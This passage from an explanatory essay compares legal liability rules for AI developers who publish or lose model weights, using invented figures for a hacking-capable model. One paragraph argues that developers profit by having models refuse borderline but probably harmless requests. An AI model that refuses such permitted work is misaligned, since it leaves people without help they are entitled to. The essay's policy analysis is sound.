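The larger the award has to be, the less likely the developer can pay it. A company worth $5 billion that faces a 10 per cent chance of owing $10 billion expects to lose at most $500 million, half the risk it created. Insurance would help, and Weil wants legislators to require cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that can't find an insurer can't release the model. But he told Filan that current policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. A policy for open weights would also have to cover copies that might still be used decades later.

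Near misses therefore have to be far more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with only ten, they can't deter the most extreme risks. Company A's invented figures imply that for each disaster there are 100 cases in which damages can be paid. With insurance up to $10 billion, that is just enough to account for a disaster costing $1 trillion.

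Open weights make this harder because victims often can't identify the model. If they could identify it in only a third of the near misses, *q* would fall to about 3.3 per cent and the award would have to rise to $30 billion. A jury might also measure all the expected harm involving the model instead of the harm its release added. If every attacker switched to Company A's model for the four months before an equivalent appeared, about $4.3 billion of expected harm would involve that model, although the release added only $1 billion.

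Weil accepts that judges would have to change the law a good deal. They currently reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Company A's award would be about seventeen times the compensation, and the award in Weil's drug trial would be 200 times. He prefers legislation, partly because developers have to know the rule before deciding what to release.

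Weil told Filan that victims might be able to sue every developer in a chain, and that a judge would decide which steps were abnormally dangerous. Strict liability would apply to those steps, and negligence to the others. If the jury charged both Company A and a rich downstream company for the whole $1 billion risk, the two together would expect to pay $2 billion. This double charge wouldn't arise if the downstream developer were a hobbyist with no money.

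### Benefits the developer doesn't keep

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft because the model made it possible. He expects virtually every court to reject that result.

His example for modified models is a university that carelessly turns a developer's weights into a bad diagnostic tool. A developer liable for every such mistake would have good reason not to share its weights, even with people who would probably do a lot of good with them. A general model also has so many uses that its developer can't foresee everything that might go wrong, or easily insure against it. The Supreme Court of California gave a similar reason when it refused to hold valve manufacturers liable for harm from other companies'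 asbestos.

These examples are objections to a wider rule than Weil's, which covers only abnormally dangerous activities. Teaching programming probably isn't one. But Ramakrishnan has a broader argument that also applies to Company A's hacking model. Developers don't capture all the benefits they create, so making them pay for all the harm will stop some releases that would have done more good than harm.

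Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is worth $3 billion to security teams, researchers and other users. Company A gains $500 million from publicity and new customers, and the expected harm is $1 billion. The expected net benefit to society is $2.5 billion, but a company that has to pay for all the harm expects to lose $500 million, so it keeps the weights private. Under negligence, a careful company can release them, because a jury that finds the release reasonable awards nothing. This argument for negligence is particularly strong for open weights, because their users pay the developer nothing.

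Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of giving developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers. In the invented example, a $3 billion grant would leave Company A with a gain of $2.5 billion, equal to the net benefit to everyone. The economist Steven Shavell has made the same argument about strict liability in general.

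Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles particular requests. If a user asks for code that is probably meant for something harmless but could be used in an attack, the developer still saves money by having its model refuse, however large the grant. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request in that kind of situation would fix the problem, and he doubts that any legislature will create one soon or that officials could run it.

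This argument is more persuasive for models behind an interface, whose developers adjust the answers all the time. Posting weights is a single decision, and a government could make a single payment for it. But officials would have to estimate a model's benefits before most people had used it. A jury in a negligence case also has to consider benefits, but it does so later, with more evidence, and only has to decide whether they justified the risk.

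Ramakrishnan also doubts that the dynamite rule fits. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to sellers. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, so Company A might escape the rule because enough competitors had released hacking models. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would have more trouble deciding which capabilities trigger the rule, because finding flaws in simple code, finding them in complicated code and running a whole attack unaided differ mainly in how much risk they create. Ramakrishnan says courts already weigh that risk in negligence cases.

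### When a disaster would bankrupt the developer

Another of Ramakrishnan's arguments concerns companies that couldn't survive a large judgment. Under strict liability, such a company loses everything after a disaster whether or not it took one more precaution, while under negligence the precaution might save it. In his example, a $5 billion developer whose model could do $200 billion of damage can choose among three safety regimes. The first three columns below use his figures. The others add each regime's cost to the developer's expected loss in court, assuming that a company that meets the required standard owes no damages.

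| Regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

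Under strict liability without punitive damages, the basic regime is the cheapest for the developer. If courts require the advanced regime, negligence makes it the cheapest, as Ramakrishnan argues. But if they require the comprehensive regime, a developer interested only in money returns to the basic one and risks bankruptcy, even though spending another $190 million would cut the expected harm by $1.8 billion. So negligence does better than plain strict liability here, but only when the required precautions cost less than the developer's expected loss from bankruptcy.

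Punitive damages after smaller accidents could give the developer a stronger incentive to choose the safest regime. If near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster and each leads to an award that takes the developer's whole $5 billion, the total cost is about $560 million for the basic regime, $325 million for the advanced one and $255 million for the comprehensive one, so the safest choice is also the cheapest. This assumes that each regime prevents near misses as effectively as it prevents disasters. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways of avoiding small accidents might be less effective against large ones. A developer might then spend its money on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the larger danger.

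Under both rules, a developer can also owe more in damages if it knew how dangerous its model was. Ramakrishnan says strict liability wouldn't fix this, because juries would still award more against a developer that knew. Weil's scheme could make the problem worse, because a developer that had put its model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent would already have done much of the jury's calculation. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough on its own, and that government bodies or independent experts must check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

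### Giving a model away

Lawyers for the families might prefer to call the model a product, as the judge in the Character.AI case did with a chatbot app. But American product liability covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and a developer that posts its weights for free may not be doing so as a business.

Ramakrishnan distinguishes releases by motive. Under the Third Restatement, a company is a commercial distributor if it gives something away to promote its other business. A company might post a good model to make models cheap, so that people spend more on whatever else it sells. He thinks such a release is arguably covered, though the point isn't settled. If a university or non-profit posts a model with no such motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply, even if a teenager downloads the model and it persuades him to hurt himself because nobody tested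 for that risk.

Judges could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but it covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put the free model into a free app would be liable for a flaw he had no part in creating. Judges could make an exception for him, but Ramakrishnan worries that each exception would make the law less predictable.

Negligence doesn't depend on a sale. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that people have wrongly assumed that the label "open source" brings immunity. He compares this supposed immunity to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. American courts once used it to dismiss claims by patients injured in charitable hospitals, but most states have since abandoned or restricted it. In Choi's view, someone who donates code or a model to the public may mean well and do a great deal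 of good, but the usual reasons for requiring care still apply.

Developers who release their work for free can fairly answer that they have no income from which to pay damages or buy insurance, and that most open-source licences tell users they take the software at their own risk. The licence is no defence against the families, who never accepted it. The lack of income is a good reason for legislators to think about insurance or a public fund, but a flooded town's compensation shouldn't depend on whether the developer charged a fee. Under Choi's argument, a jury can still count the benefits of a free release when it decides whether the release was careless, but the developer can't use those benefits to avoid the question altogether.

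On this view, Company A owes nothing after the careful release but has to pay after the careless one, whether or not it earned anything. A student who posts a small translation model has the same duty but can meet it with much less effort.

### Rules that protect the model's maker

Ng has compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks the law should regulate the blender rather than the motor, and that liability belongs with "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". The company that builds a medical chatbot earns money from the service, can test for the mistakes that matter to its patients, and knows those patients, which the company that made the general model does not.

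Ng's rule works well for the university's diagnostic tool, where a rich and identifiable institution chose the use, but badly for the water system, where only the attacker turned the model into an application. Someone could also argue that a model specially trained to find security holes is already an application, in which case the rule might not protect Company A. For a general model, the rule would protect careful and careless releases equally, so the developer would have no financial reason to run a test.

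Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. Private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify developers that follow good safety practices, and developers could choose whether to join. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that advocates of liability have a point about encouraging developers to compete on safety.

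His rule has an advantage over a jury trial because specialists would examine the model before release, while the company could still change its plans. It could also reduce the legal risk of testing for dangers, if a developer had to report its test results to get the certificate and could rely on the certificate afterwards. The Illinois bill introduced in February 2026 offers a similar trade, but a developer could qualify mostly by publishing its own documents.

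The weak point is the certifier. If developers choose and pay the bodies that certify them, those bodies have a reason to be lenient, and government supervision would have to make up for that. For open weights, a certificate based on the developer's safeguards would be nearly worthless, so the certifier would have to test the model with its refusals removed and decide whether that version was safe to publish. After a careful, certified release, the families would get nothing, because they could sue only the attacker and the hobbyist.

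The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents, makes power companies buy insurance and caps what they owe. Weil objects that a cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes that no regulator knows how to prevent. Ball's protection doesn't compensate victims unless legislators add a fund, so his proposal depends almost entirely on how good the inspections are.

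Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, thinks responsibility should follow control. This rule suits ordinary open-source software, whose developers can't see or stop what users do with it, while a company that runs the software for paying customers can. The rule would also place some responsibility on websites that host models, since a site that knows it is hosting a hacking model with its safeguards removed can take it down.

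For weights, liability depends on when the developer must have had control. If the test is control at the time of the attack, Company A owes nothing because it had no control after either release, and a developer could escape responsibility by giving up control. If the test is control at the time of the decision, as it was for Novartis in California, Company A has to answer for what it did before the upload. The second test seems the fairer reading of Buytaert's principle for something nobody can recall, but it returns to the question of whether the company used its control with reasonable care.

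### Stolen weights

Each rule so far has to address weights sold by an employee as well as weights posted by the company. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan notes, a developer can be liable for storing a dangerous model carelessly, as the Florida court held for anthrax. Product liability doesn't apply to stolen weights, because the developer hasn't distributed them. Weil wants developers to pay for harm from stolen weights too, but accepts that they may be unable to keep out a hostile government's hackers, so he also wants security rules and direct government help.

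Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, has warned against holding developers liable only when their weights are stolen, because that would reward publishing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that Company A spends $30 million a year on security and still faces a 5 per cent yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $1 billion in damages. Its expected cost of keeping the weights private is therefore $80 million a year. If publishing carries no liability, the company can avoid that cost by posting the weights, which makes them available to everyone, including potential thieves.

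A court could unintentionally create this problem by following the anthrax case for weights in storage but treating their release as an ordinary accepted activity, like selling cars, that carries no duty to strangers. California's frontier law has a mild version of the same gap because its security requirement covers only unreleased weights. Buytaert's rule also has the gap if control counts only at the time of the attack.

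Liability rules should sometimes treat published weights differently from stolen ones. A company that publishes weights chooses to do so and can weigh the benefits first, while a theft has no benefits to weigh and may happen despite good security. But a developer shouldn't be better off for having published weights that it would otherwise have had a duty to guard.

| Rule | Careful release | Careless release | Theft | Published paper |
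|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil: strict liability and punitive damages | Pays, with a smaller punitive award | Pays, with a larger punitive award | Probably pays | Nothing |
| Ramakrishnan: negligence | Nothing | Pays, unless a judge finds no duty | Pays if security was careless | Almost certainly nothing |
| Product liability | Pays if the release was commercial and the model defective | The same | Nothing | Nothing |
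| Choi: no immunity for free releases | Nothing | Pays, even if the release was free | Pays if security was careless | No special immunity, but probably no duty |
| Ng: applications only | Nothing, for a general model | Nothing, for a general model | Nothing, taken literally | Nothing |
| Ball: protection for certified developers | Nothing | Pays if uncertified and negligent | Depends on how the law defines misuse | Nothing to certify |
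| Buytaert: responsibility follows control | Depends on when control counts | Depends on when control counts | Pays if it guarded the weights badly | Close to nothing |

### What reaches the author of a paper

The rules differ sharply for weights but hardly at all for papers. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits is strongest for a paper, because its authors give away nearly all its value and often earn nothing from it. Choi's argument removes an excuse but does not establish a duty, and judges have good reasons not to recognise one for publishing research. Ng would regard a training method as further from any application than a model is. Under Buytaert's principle, the author would be responsible only for choosing to publish, and Ball's certifiers would have no system to inspect.

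Weil, who wants the most liability for models, does not think it can cover harm that a release causes by helping or spurring competitors. If a terrorist group modified an open Llama model and used it to build a biological weapon, he thinks Meta might plausibly be liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned enough from Llama to catch up, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model injured someone, he thinks Meta could not plausibly be held liable. He applies the same reasoning to any developer that releases information about how it built its system, although he accepts that this can materially increase the danger.

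That description fits a paper on a training method better than it fits the weights. In the invented calculation, Company A's paper might add to the risk by helping every other laboratory build its hacking model sooner, including models Company A never sees. No victim could trace an injury back through that chain, so *q* would be zero and there would be no payable case to which Weil's formula could attach the charge. Weil suggests regulating open releases directly. A regulator who tried to extend that to papers would face free-speech protections for research, and would have to judge which ideas were dangerous before anyone had built anything with them.
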